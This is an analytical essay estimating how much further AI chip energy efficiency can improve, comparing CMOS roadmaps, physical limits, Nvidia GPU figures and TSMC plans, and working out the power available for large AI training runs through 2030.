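The chapter in IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) covers mainstream, high-volume manufacturing over the next 15 years. The roadmap therefore forecasts what companies could make and sell, and a dimension can stop shrinking in it for reasons other than physics. In a passage that Veedrac quotes, the roadmap attributes slower shrinking to the gains chipmakers are getting from advanced packaging and from designing circuits and manufacturing processes together. For example, moving the power wires to the back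 of the chip makes circuits smaller without shrinking any critical dimensions. Veedrac thinks the delay could mean that scaling has hit a plateau, or that engineers keep finding easier things to do first.

Imec's 2026 roadmap gives a gate pitch close to the IRDS's. It also gives the height of a standard cell, the block from which designers assemble logic. Gate pitch multiplied by cell height is a common measure of the area that logic takes up.

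| Generation | Year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

Logic would become 3.25 times as dense in about twelve years, compared with 64 times at the old pace of doubling every two years. Most of the improvement would come from shorter cells, and imec expects manufacturers to stack the two transistors of each CMOS pair from 2033. Tom's Hardware notes that stacking will make cooling harder, because the heat per unit of area rises with the number of transistors.

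### Energy per signal

Higher density helps a developer short of power only if the energy per operation also falls. *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (Frank and Edwards, 2023) analyzes the industry's 2022 IRDS figures for a typical logic signal. In those figures, the signal's energy reaches a minimum of around 0.2 femtojoules by about 2030, and efficiency improves only about twofold between 2022 and 2037.

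A signal of 0.2 femtojoules is close to a physical limit, even though it is still about 70,000 times the Landauer limit, because of thermal noise in the transistor's channel, the sliver of silicon through which the current flows. The channel holds much less energy than the whole signal, which must also charge wires and the gates of other transistors. Frank and Edwards put that overhead at 30 to 40 times, so the channel's energy is close to the level of thermal noise while the whole signal is far above it. They guess that there is room for another factor of about four beyond the roadmap's factor of two before noise causes trouble, or eight in all. Their closing estimate is a factor of 2 to 12, depending on how far below the standard supply voltage a chip can work.

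In the roadmap, density grows faster than efficiency. Its transistors could deliver 14.6 times as much computing per square millimetre by 2037, but only if chips gave off seven or eight times as much heat. A 700-watt GPU would become a 5,600-watt GPU of the same size. Designers could instead hold the heat constant by slowing the clock from 3.18 gigahertz to 440 megahertz, but throughput would then only double.

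Frank runs a research programme on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and the case for funding it is stronger if ordinary CMOS is near its limit. But he took the twofold figure from the industry's roadmap. As an alternative, he favours adiabatic circuits, which recover charge. In the preliminary analysis, these could be up to about 400 times as efficient as conventional circuits at the same voltage, not counting the extra circuitry they need. Frank and Edwards count them as CMOS because they use the same transistors, but Ho and colleagues do not.

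A limit on energy per signal also does not set a limit on energy per FLOP, because a better design can use fewer signals per FLOP. Frank and Edwards compare ASCI Red and Frontier, the world's top-ranked supercomputers in 1997 and 2022. Frontier performed about 41,600 times as many operations per joule. They attribute a factor of about 200 to better devices and about 208 to better architecture, so half of the progress (on a logarithmic scale) would have been possible with no change in the energy of a switch.

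### Are wires already at their limit?

The most pessimistic physical argument comes from Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay mainly about how close the human brain comes to the limits of computation. Cannell divides a wire into tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the quantum wavelength of an electron with an energy of one electronvolt. On his account, each tile must dissipate at least enough energy to keep the bit distinguishable from noise. For reliable signals he takes this to be about one electronvolt, or roughly 10^-19 joules:

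**10^-19 J per nm × 10^6 nm per mm = 10^-13 J per mm**

Sending one bit one millimetre would then take about 100 femtojoules, or perhaps 10 at a tenth of a volt with complex error correction. Cannell points out that real wires use about 100 femtojoules. At 2 picofarads per centimetre and 0.7 volts, a full cycle of charging and discharging takes 98 femtojoules per millimetre. If his figure is a true minimum, ordinary wires can hardly become more efficient.

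He allows somewhat more improvement for whole GPUs. A GPU made in 2021 moved a few hundred electrons for each switch, and he estimates that transistors working with single electrons could cut about 100 watts to 1. But each of those transistors would need perhaps ten segments of wire, so he thinks the practical gap is closer to 10-fold than 100-fold. In practice, he expects energy use to improve less than tenfold and density to increase up to 100-fold. He concludes that much of a future chip would have to be idle at any given moment or need extreme cooling.

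*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* rejects the tile model. Suppose the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometre wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal travels at a good fraction of the speed of light, so it crosses the wire in about a hundredth of that time, and the voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy loss for copying one bit over another because four possible states of the pair (00, 01, 10 and 11) become two (00 and 11). Neighbouring parts of this wire were never in different states, so no states are lost and the principle requires no energy loss.

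The wire loses CV² of energy when it is charged, and at a lower voltage this loss would fall below Cannell's figure. The essay treats the match between his figure and real wires as a coincidence. This seems right, because the usual formula for a capacitor predicts the same losses without any tiles, and also predicts how they change with voltage.

However, the correction changes very little for existing technology, because ordinary transistors still need about half a volt. One way around this is a tiny piezoelectric voltage converter at each gate, which a group at IBM worked on and apparently abandoned. Another is a miniature mechanical switch that works by physical contact. Cannell was probably wrong to call the wire energy a physical floor, but his estimate is a reasonable guide to how much energy wires will use as long as CMOS transistors drive them.

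A chip's power rating can also be used to argue that little headroom remains. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, has 76 billion transistors, a 2.2-gigahertz clock and a rating of 450 watts. If half of the transistors switch in each clock cycle, each switch takes about 5×10^-18 joules, only two or three times an often-cited end point for CMOS of about 2×10^-18 joules. The result depends heavily on the assumed share of transistors that switch. If it is one in ten, as Ho and colleagues assume for the H100, the energy per switch and the apparent headroom are both five times higher.

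Clock speed also affects energy use. A gaming card runs at a high clock speed, which requires a high voltage, and the last increases in speed take a disproportionate amount of energy. Chips built for battery-powered devices show how much this matters. The A16 in Apple's iPhone 14 has 16 billion transistors and draws about 3.6 watts. If half of them switched a billion times a second, each switch would take about 4.5×10^-19 joules, less than a quarter of the supposed minimum. A shipping product can't use less than the true minimum, so either far fewer transistors are switching or the supposed minimum is too high. Either way, the 4090 has more room to improve its efficiency than the first calculation suggested, though a buyer can get some of that improvement today by running the chip more slowly.

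Around the end of 2021, Cannell gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would perform ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain, so he didn't forecast an immediate halt. Veedrac, who was more pessimistic, reports in *The pace of progress, 4 years later* that the gain so far is about 2.9-fold in FP16 and in 8-bit integers, and would be roughly 8-fold by 2028 at the same pace. Both figures come from the AI model Claude, and the second looks slightly high, since 2.9-fold in four years is equivalent to about 6.4-fold in seven. Reaching Cannell's tenfold gain by 2028 would require somewhat faster progress.

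### The floor set by physics

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chips can improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm. This figure is Ho and colleagues' 200-fold estimate, rounded, so it adds no independent support for their result.

The other figure, about six orders of magnitude, is a separate calculation from the Landauer limit. A joule is enough to erase at most 3×10^20 bits at room temperature. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, which erases 8 bits, and Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps:

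**3×10^20 ÷ 10 = 3×10^19 FLOP/J**

This limit is 6.5 orders of magnitude, or a factor of three million, above today's efficiency of about 10^13 FLOP/J. The H100 reaches only about 3×10^12 FLOP/J in FP8, so the gap from that chip would be seven orders of magnitude.

No ordinary circuit could reach Forethought's larger figure. The 44 kT that an H100 would need for reliable switching is around 63 times the Landauer limit, and this alone reduces the gap to 4.7 orders of magnitude. Ten erasures per operation is also very few, because an 8-bit multiplier has about 1,200 transistors by the square rule, and in a conventional circuit every one that switches turns energy into heat. Forethought presents the note as rough, and its larger figure is best read as the limit for some unknown technology that replaces both CMOS transistors and the way they are wired together.

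### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | What it limits | Room left | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | FLOP/J of CMOS chips | 207× the H100 | Ranges for transistors, wires and voltage |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu | FP32 speed of one GPU | Up to about 6× the MI355X | Past trends, stopped at a size limit |
| Veedrac | Transistors per unit of area | 20–100× GPUs of 2021 | Industry roadmap, then stacking |
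| IEEE | Gate pitch | 1.26× by 2037 | Industry projections |
| Imec | Area of a logic cell | 3.25× by 2038 | Research roadmap |
| Frank and Edwards | Energy of a logic signal | 2–12× from 2022 | Industry roadmap and thermal noise |
| Cannell | Energy of switches and wires | 10–100×, nearer 10 | Minimum energy per nanometre of wire |
| Forethought, current paradigm | FLOP/J | About 100× | Ho and colleagues |
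| Forethought, Landauer limit | FLOP/J in an 8-bit format | About 3,000,000× | Ten bit erasures per operation |

Many of these figures can be true together. Transistors could become 20 times as dense while the energy of each signal only halves. Veedrac and Frank would then both be right, and chips would run hot or slow. FP32 speed could stop growing while tensor cores improve. A manufacturer can also raise the speed of a "chip" without saving any energy per operation by joining two pieces of silicon in one package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell.

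The real disagreement about physics is between Ho and colleagues on one side and Frank and Cannell on the other, and it is narrower than it first appears. Frank's 12-fold figure seems to assume a supply of about 0.245 volts, almost the same as the 0.24-volt midpoint of the range in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. So voltage can't explain why one estimate is 17 times the other.

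The difference must come mostly from the other inputs. At the midpoints of their ranges, Ho and colleagues assume wires about a fifth as long as the H100's, with a third of the capacitance per unit of length, and about a third as many switches for each FP16 operation. The number of switches depends on chip design, which Frank's figure doesn't cover. The shorter wires are harder to believe, because at five gate pitches per wire, the midpoint length of 49 nanometres needs a gate pitch of about 10 nanometres, and Imec plans a pitch of 39 nanometres in 2038.

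Gate pitch may be too strict a test, because shorter cells also bring transistors closer together. If wire length shrinks with the square root of cell area, imec's plans would make wires about 1.8 times shorter by 2038, whereas the model's midpoint requires a factor of five. Assuming these longer wires would lower the central estimate from 207 to as little as about 80, a factor of 2.7. Stacked logic might recover some of this loss if manufacturers can cool it.

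None of the roadmaps rules out a 200-fold gain at some later date. They cover what manufacturers expect to produce in volume, which excludes chips that are physically possible but too slow or too expensive to sell. For a developer with a fixed supply of power, though, the roadmaps matter more than the limit. They project about a twofold gain from the energy of each signal by 2037, so most of the efficiency gained before 2030 will have to come from lower voltages or from chips that need fewer signals for each FLOP.

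## Where have the gains in AI chips come from, and which sources remain?

Smaller transistors explain only a small part of the recent progress in AI chips. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, compares Nvidia's K20X of 2012 with its B200 of 2024. In those twelve years a single chip became about 5,000 times faster at running AI models, and he divides the gain roughly like this:

| Source | Gain | Share of the total (log scale) |
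|---|---|---|
| Fewer bits per number, from 32 down to 4 | 32× | 41% |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5× | 30% |
| Smaller transistors, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3× | 13% |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2× | 8% |
| More silicon per chip | 2× | 8% |

The factors multiply to 4,800. The first thousandfold of this growth took ten years, and NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* calls it "Huang's law", after the company's chief executive.

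Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, less than speed did, which implies that one chip's power consumption roughly quadrupled. Most of the efficiency gain also comes from changing the kind of operation the chip performs. Without the factor of 32 from the number format and the factor of 2 from sparsity, efficiency rose about 20-fold at equal precision, or 28% a year.

Dally's breakdown is approximate, and its factors depend on one another. For example, an instruction can use thousands of extra multipliers at once only if the chip has room for them, and smaller transistors made that room. Rahman likewise lists higher transistor counts, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI among the main causes of faster chips. Without the number format and sparsity, Dally's factors multiply to a 75-fold gain, or 43% a year, which is fairly close to Rahman's trend of 36% a year for 16-bit speed.

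### Gains that can happen only once

Before a GPU multiplies anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. In Dally's figures for an older 45-nanometre process, this overhead takes about 30 picojoules per instruction, regardless of how much arithmetic the instruction does. One 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5 picojoules. Early chips that did one multiply-add per instruction therefore used about twenty times as much energy on overhead as on arithmetic.

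Nvidia's Volta generation introduced tensor cores, which multiply two small matrices with a single instruction. That instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic, as much as 73 separate multiply-adds, but its overhead is 30 picojoules, the same as for a single multiply-add. The total energy per multiply-add therefore falls from 31.5 picojoules to about 1.9. Overhead is now about a fifth of the total, so eliminating it would save only another fifth.

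Sparsity is a smaller gain of the same kind. In Nvidia's scheme, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero, and the chip skips them, which doubles its rated speed. This works much better for a finished model than for one whose weights are still changing. Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, has a more flexible version that skips values close to zero. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes it as an option that users switch on when running a model, and Nvidia rates Rubin's training speed without it.

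Lower precision has been the largest source of gains, but little further gain is left in it. Dally credited the two halvings from 32 bits to 8 with a factor of 16, as the square rule predicts. The third halving, from 8 bits to 4, added only a factor of 2. Only two more halvings are possible, because they would reduce each number to a single bit.

### Nvidia's chips at equal precision

Speeds in the next table are dense (without sparsity), in units of 10^15 operations per second. Most come directly from Nvidia, including the FP8 and FP4 speeds of the H100 and both Blackwell chips. Nvidia also gives the power of these chips, while Dally gives the H100's FP16 speed. Nvidia lists a pair of Blackwell GPUs at 10 in FP16 with sparsity. Halving that for a single GPU, and again to remove sparsity, gives 2.5.

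| Chip | Maximum power | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1 | 2 | none |
| Blackwell | 1,200 W | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1,400 W | about 2.5 | 5 | 15 |
| Rubin | 1,800–2,300 W (unofficial) | 4 | 17.5 | 35 |

Blackwell Ultra's FP16 speed is assumed to be half its FP8 speed, the ratio Lockwood lists for the B300, a slightly slower version. Rubin's speeds are from NVIDIA, but its power draw is less certain. *NVIDIA Rubin Platform*, a post on the cloud company Vast.ai's site, gives an unofficial figure of 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.8 in earlier reports.

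Energy efficiency is speed divided by power, given here in trillions of operations per joule. The last row is Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate of the CMOS ceiling, converted from FP4 using the square rule.

| Chip | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 | 2.9 | none |
| Blackwell | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 1.8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Rubin | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 | 15–19 |
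| CMOS ceiling | 290 | 1,200 | 4,700 |

Blackwell is mostly a bigger H100. It joins two pieces of silicon, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and has 2.6 times as many transistors and 2.5 times the speed. The manufacturing process hardly changed. Energy efficiency still rose by 46%, because each half does 25% more work than an H100 and uses about 600 watts instead of 700.

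Blackwell Ultra is less efficient than Blackwell for a developer who trains in FP8, because it has the same speed in that format and a higher maximum power. In FP4, it does about 29% more operations per joule than Blackwell.

Rubin continues this shift toward fewer bits. Its FP16 efficiency is between 17% lower and 7% higher than Blackwell's, depending on which power figure is right, while its FP8 efficiency is about twice Blackwell's. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in FP16, compared with 2 times for earlier chips, so Nvidia seems to no longer devote much silicon to 16-bit arithmetic.

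From Nvidia's H100 in 2022 to Rubin four years later, efficiency grew by 5 to 12% a year in FP16 and by 28 to 36% a year in FP8. The FP8 figure is more useful for training, but part of that growth comes from reassigning silicon that used to serve FP16, and designers can't keep doing that.

### Counting lower precision twice

The H100's estimated 207-fold headroom compares the chip with the ceiling at the same precision, so it excludes any gain from using fewer bits. Rubin does 11 to 14 times as many FP4 operations per joule as the H100 does FP16 operations, but part of that gain comes from using fewer bits. Dividing 207 by 11 to 14 would therefore understate the remaining headroom, putting it at only about 15- to 19-fold.

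When Rubin and the ceiling are compared in the same format, the remaining gain is about 130 to 170 times in FP16, 120 to 150 times in FP8 and 240 to 310 times in FP4. The gap is largest in FP4 because halving the bits raises the ceiling fourfold under the square rule but only doubles Rubin's speed. Only the FP4 figure requires no conversion of the ceiling.

### Does training work at 4 bits?

A 4-bit floating-point number in the usual format can take only fifteen values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Nvidia's version, NVFP4, rescales these values to fit the data. According to Nvidia, each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole array shares a 32-bit one.

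Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.012. With a scale factor of 0.002, it becomes 6, the largest value on the grid, but every number in the block smaller than 0.0005 rounds to zero. Small blocks help because one unusually large number can then reduce the precision of only 15 others. The block's scale factor adds half a bit per number, so NVFP4 reduces memory use by a factor of about 1.8 compared with FP8, rather than 2.

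Converting a trained model to FP4 reduces its accuracy very little. NVIDIA reports that its 15-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model scored 64.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in a 16-bit format and 64.5% after conversion to FP4. The 340-billion-parameter version scored 81.1% in both formats.

Training is harder because the chip must also calculate gradients, the corrections it applies to each parameter, which vary widely in size. If rounding pushes many of them in the same direction, the errors add up over the steps of a run. Developers usually keep a master copy of the parameters at higher precision, so that small corrections aren't lost, and run the most sensitive layers with more bits. NVIDIA recommends NVFP4 for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, and gives Rubin a separate 4-bit rating for training.

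Two training runs that differ only in numerical precision would provide stronger evidence than a manufacturer's recommendation. The important measurement would be the gap in loss, the model's error, at the end of training, because a developer has to use extra computation to close that gap.

Even if the method works, FP4 would make training less than twice as fast as FP8. If a fifth of the operations stay in FP8, the speed-up falls from 2 times to 1.67, and if the run also needs 10% more training to reach the same loss, the speed-up falls to about 1.5. Forecasts of the largest runs can therefore more safely assume FP8, and treat FP4 as a possible one-time gain of 1.5 to 2 times.

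### What TSMC plans up to 2029

Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC describes each new process by how much less power a circuit needs at the same speed, or how much faster it runs at the same power. A customer can have either gain in full or some of both. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) collects the figures:

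| Process | Volume production | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | 15–20% below N2P |
| N2U | 2028 | 8–10% below N2P |
| A14 | 2028 | 25–30% below N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | no figure; 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | no figure; below A16 |

TSMC scheduled its "2-nanometre" process, N2, for volume production in late 2025 (TSMC, 2025). N2P is a refinement of N2. TSMC (2026) says that, in versions meant for cars, N2 is 15 to 20% faster than the preceding N3 process at the same power.

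A16 and A12 are the processes aimed at AI chips. Tom's Hardware expects A12 to improve on A16 by about as much as A14 improves on N2. On that assumption, the whole step from N2P to A12 would raise efficiency by:

- **low case:** 1/0.85 × 1/0.75 ≈ 1.57
- **high case:** 1/0.80 × 1/0.70 ≈ 1.79

This gain works out to 12 to 16% a year over the four years from N2 in 2025 to A12 in 2029. That is considerably faster than the industry roadmap, which projects a roughly twofold gain per signal by 2037. However, TSMC's numbers are targets for a sales announcement, and they apply to logic, not memory. Growth of 28 or 40% a year over the same four years would require a factor of 2.7 or 3.8, so chip designers would have to find another factor of 1.5 to 2.4. A12 will do little for training runs before 2030, because customers still have to build, ship and install the chips after volume production starts.

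Three technologies come up in nearly every account of these plans.

**Gate-all-around transistors** replace FinFETs at N2. In a FinFET, the gate covers three sides of a raised silicon fin. The new transistors carry current through a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet. The gate therefore controls the channel better, so less current leaks when the transistor is off, and designers can lower the voltage a little without losing speed.

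TSMC will introduce **backside power delivery** with A16. In ordinary chips, the wires that supply power and the wires that carry signals share limited space above the transistors. A16 will put the power wires underneath, where they can be shorter and thicker and so lose less voltage. This matters most for large chips that draw over a kilowatt.

**High-NA lithography** prints finer patterns than current extreme-ultraviolet machines. The smallest feature a machine can print is proportional to the wavelength of its light divided by its numerical aperture (NA), a measure of how wide a cone of light the optics collect. High-NA machines raise the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, so features can be 40% smaller. But they expose only half the area at a time, which is a problem for AI chips that already fill a current machine's full exposure area.

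Intel plans to use High-NA machines for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC doesn't plan to use them for any process through 2029. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, called them "very, very expensive" and said that the company keeps finding improvements without them. High-NA mainly affects density, so the wait matters relatively little to an AI developer with limited electrical power.

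### Bigger packages, faster memory and more watts

Joining more silicon in one package can continue for years. TSMC now makes packages with 5.5 times the area of a single lithography exposure. It plans a 14-exposure package for 2028, enough for about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks. A wafer-sized, 40-exposure system should follow in 2029. Ten dies use about ten times as much power as one, so the gain in FLOP/J comes only from shorter connections between them.

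Chips have also become faster by drawing more power. Epoch AI found that power per chip grew by only a few percent a year over the long run. Between the H100 and Rubin, it rose by roughly 27 to 35% a year, if the unofficial figures are right. Speed gained this way doesn't help a developer whose limit is the grid connection.

Memory is harder to classify because faster memory doesn't change a chip's peak rating, but it reduces the time that the arithmetic units spend waiting. NVIDIA gives a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100, 8 for Blackwell and 19.2 for Rubin. Arithmetic speed has grown even faster. At full speed in FP8, an H100 performs about 600 operations for each byte it can fetch and Rubin performs about 900, so software has to reuse each number more often to keep the chip busy.

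The effect of memory is clearest for AI agents, which read long histories as they work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Training runs reuse each number more, so they will usually benefit less.

Faster memory also uses a growing share of a chip's power. At the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues assume, running memory at full bandwidth would use about a fifth of an H100's maximum power, 27% of Blackwell's and 33 to 43% of Rubin's. The estimate for Rubin is likely too high because newer memory probably needs less energy per bit. Still, the trend makes memory one of the best remaining targets for improvement.

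*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) states that AI systems already use more energy to move data than to compute with it. Its main proposals are to stack memory directly on top of logic, which shortens the wires, and to do some of the computing inside the memory. It sets a goal of making AI training and running 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, or about a doubling every year. That goal includes better algorithms and models, so it isn't a forecast for FLOP/J.

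Dally expects better sparsity, number formats and data movement to give about another factor of 10 combined, but he gives no date. The improvements in sparsity and number formats would help less with training than with running finished models. He estimates that smaller, more specialised models could add a further factor of 10 to 100, but they would do so by reducing the number of operations per task, not the energy per operation.

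### Why the published trends differ

The efficiency of the GPUs that developers used to train models between 2010 and 2024 grew by a factor of about 1.28 a year. Epoch AI finds a factor of 1.4 a year for leading chips. If these rates held from 2024 to 2030, efficiency would grow 4.4-fold at the lower rate and 7.5-fold at the higher one.

The higher rate tracks the most efficient chips available, while the lower rate tracks the chips actually used, some of which were already several years old when a run started. The gap between the leading chips and the rest also widens when each generation brings a large improvement, as with the arrival of tensor cores.

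Dally's gain of 1,250-fold over twelve years, or 81% a year, looks incompatible with both. Most of the difference comes from precision and sparsity, and without them his figures give the same 28% a year as the GPUs used for training. The exact match is partly luck, because he rounded all his factors, but FP8 growth from the H100 to Rubin is similar, at 28 to 36% a year. For a run that stays at one precision, 28% a year seems a better guide to growth through 2030 than 40%. The slow FP16 growth and TSMC's 12 to 16% a year both suggest that even 28% will take effort to achieve.

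Price-performance has grown faster, by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI measures it in bit-operations, the number of operations multiplied by the bits in each, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision doesn't count as a gain. The 90% confidence interval is wide, at 36 to 66%, because the three years include only one big change of chip generation. Price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, and most of the growth came with the switch to Blackwell. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

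A developer training in FP8 gains less performance per dollar than the average suggests. In Epoch AI's data, the GB300, which uses Blackwell Ultra, gives about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. The GB300 is 50% faster in FP4, which implies that it costs about 13% more. But the two are equally fast in FP8, so the GB300 gives less FP8 performance per dollar. The average also includes chips that Google and Amazon get at close to production cost, while customers who rent those chips pay more.

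Price-performance has also risen faster than efficiency from one generation to the next. At the end of 2025, a GB200 delivered 1.76 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, but its FP8 efficiency was only 1.46 times as high.

### From the chip to the data centre

GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. Epoch AI calculates this from three overheads at peak operation. The servers need 1.53 times the power of their GPUs, since they also contain ordinary processors and connections. Network switches and other equipment raise this by a factor of 1.14, and cooling and losses in power conversion by another 1.4:

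**1.53 × 1.14 × 1.4 = 2.44, and 1/2.44 = 41%**

Other estimates are higher. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that GPUs can use 50 to 60% of the energy in the largest data centres. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* estimates that servers as a whole use around 75% of the energy in large sites built for AI, compared with 63% in Epoch AI's calculation. Cooling probably explains much of the gap, because Epoch AI uses the overhead at peak load, which determines the size of the grid connection needed, and the average overhead over a year is lower. If cooling and conversion added 10% instead of 40%, the GPUs' share would rise to 52%.

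Epoch AI's ratio implies that 10,000 H100s drawing 7 megawatts would need a facility of about 17 megawatts. The ratio comes from Blackwell systems, so it is only approximate for older chips like the H100.

The overhead also reduces the benefit of better GPUs. Suppose GPUs needed half as much energy per operation, while the other computing equipment needed as much as before and cooling stayed proportional to the total. For every watt the GPUs used to draw, the facility's consumption would fall from 2.44 watts to (0.5 + 0.74) × 1.4 = 1.74 watts. The same site could then do 1.4 times as much computing, rather than twice as much. Even if the GPUs used no energy, it could do only 2.3 times as much.

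That case is pessimistic because the rest of the equipment improves too. A server with faster GPUs doesn't need proportionally more ordinary processors. ServeTheHome reports that Rubin's liquid cooling works with water at 45°C, warm enough that many sites won't need chillers. Smoothing the spikes in a rack's power use cuts its peak during training by 13%, and Nvidia expects this and related measures to let the same power supply support up to 40% more GPUs. TSMC says that putting optical connections inside the package makes them twice as power-efficient as plug-in modules.

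Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, or 2,500 watts per GPU including all overheads. If a GPU draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts at its maximum, that leaves 200 to 700 watts for everything else, much less than Epoch AI's overheads would require. The GPUs would probably have to run below their maximum power most of the time. But Nvidia's speed for the whole site, 7×10^20 FP8 operations per second, is 40,000 times the peak speed of one GPU.

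On paper, such a site does about four times as much FP8 computing per joule as a Blackwell site with Epoch AI's overheads, although its chips are only about twice as efficient. Some of the difference may come from real savings in cooling and power management. The rest would disappear if the GPUs cannot hold their peak speed on the power they receive.

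## How large a training run could be powered in 2030?

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a developer could carry out a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, which is 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4. It expected electric power to limit training runs before any other constraint did, so much of the forecast depends on a power calculation.

The calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta trained in 72 days on 16,000 H100s. Each chip uses 700 watts. The rest of the computing equipment increases the power needed per chip by a factor of 1.96, and cooling and power distribution increase it by another factor of 1.2. The total is about 1,700 watts per GPU, or 27 megawatts for the cluster. The run took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, so the chips must have averaged about 38% of their peak FP16 speed.

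Training compute for the largest models had been growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. Epoch AI extended that trend for six years:

**3.8×10^25 × 4.1^6 ≈ 2×10^29 FLOP**

This is about 5,000 times the computation of the Llama run, but Epoch AI expected power to grow much less. If chip efficiency kept improving by 28% a year, chips would do four times as much computation per joule by 2030. A switch from FP16 to FP8 would double that. Runs would also last three times as long, because their length had been growing by 20% a year.

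**5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 208, and 208 × 27 MW ≈ 6 GW**

Epoch AI describes the 2030 run as 24 times more "power-efficient", but only a factor of eight comes from using less energy. The remaining factor of three comes from running longer, which reduces the power needed at any moment but not the total energy. Multiplying power by duration gives about 47 gigawatt-hours for the Llama run. A 6-gigawatt run lasting 216 days would use about 31,000 gigawatt-hours, or 0.7% of the electricity that the United States generated in 2023.

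The run length is the least certain of the three factors. Elsewhere in the same forecast, Epoch AI says runs probably won't exceed six months unless hardware and software progress slows, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need 6.8 gigawatts to finish in six months, or 12 gigawatts to finish in 100 days, about the length of GPT-4's run.

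### One campus or many

Epoch AI thought a single campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts was likely by 2030. Amazon's contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre was a precedent for the lower end. The upper end came from press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a 5-gigawatt campus called Stargate. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said sites for 1 gigawatt exist but one for 5 would be hard to find. For comparison, the nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the country, had connections for a combined 5 gigawatts.

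A developer could also spread one run over several regions. To estimate how much power that would provide, Epoch AI started with the total capacity of US data centres, about 40 gigawatts. Growth of 15% a year would raise this to about 90 gigawatts in 2030. Non-AI data centres would need 60 gigawatts, leaving 30 for AI. The company with the largest share might hold a third of that and use 80% of its share for training, which would give one run about 8 gigawatts.

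This estimate is very sensitive to the growth rate because the power left for AI is the difference between two large numbers. If total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, only 11 gigawatts would remain for AI, and the largest run would get about 3. With 20% growth, the largest run would get about 15. Epoch AI's 80% interval is therefore wide, from 2 to 45 gigawatts.

| | Power | Training compute |
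|---|---|---|
| One campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP |
| Several regions | 2–45 GW | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP |

A training run can be split between regions because each site can process its own share of the data and exchange parameter updates with the others only once per batch. Google has trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. Epoch AI expected the links between sites to carry 4 to 20 petabits per second by 2030, enough for runs of 3×10^29 FLOP or more. It considered power harder to secure than bandwidth. In October 2025, Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but thought developers would probably build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

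### What 5 gigawatts can do

Take a 5-gigawatt campus that runs H100s in FP16 for 300 days (2.59×10^7 seconds) at 40% utilisation. Of every 1,700 watts, 700 reach the GPUs. The power identity gives:

**5×10^9 W × 700/1,700 × 1.43×10^12 FLOP/J × 0.4 × 2.59×10^7 s ≈ 3×10^28 FLOP**

The next table keeps the power, time and utilisation the same and changes only the chips. It assumes the other equipment and cooling improve as fast as the GPUs.

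| Chips | Training compute |
|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 3.0×10^28 FLOP |
| Four times as efficient, FP16 | 1.2×10^29 FLOP |
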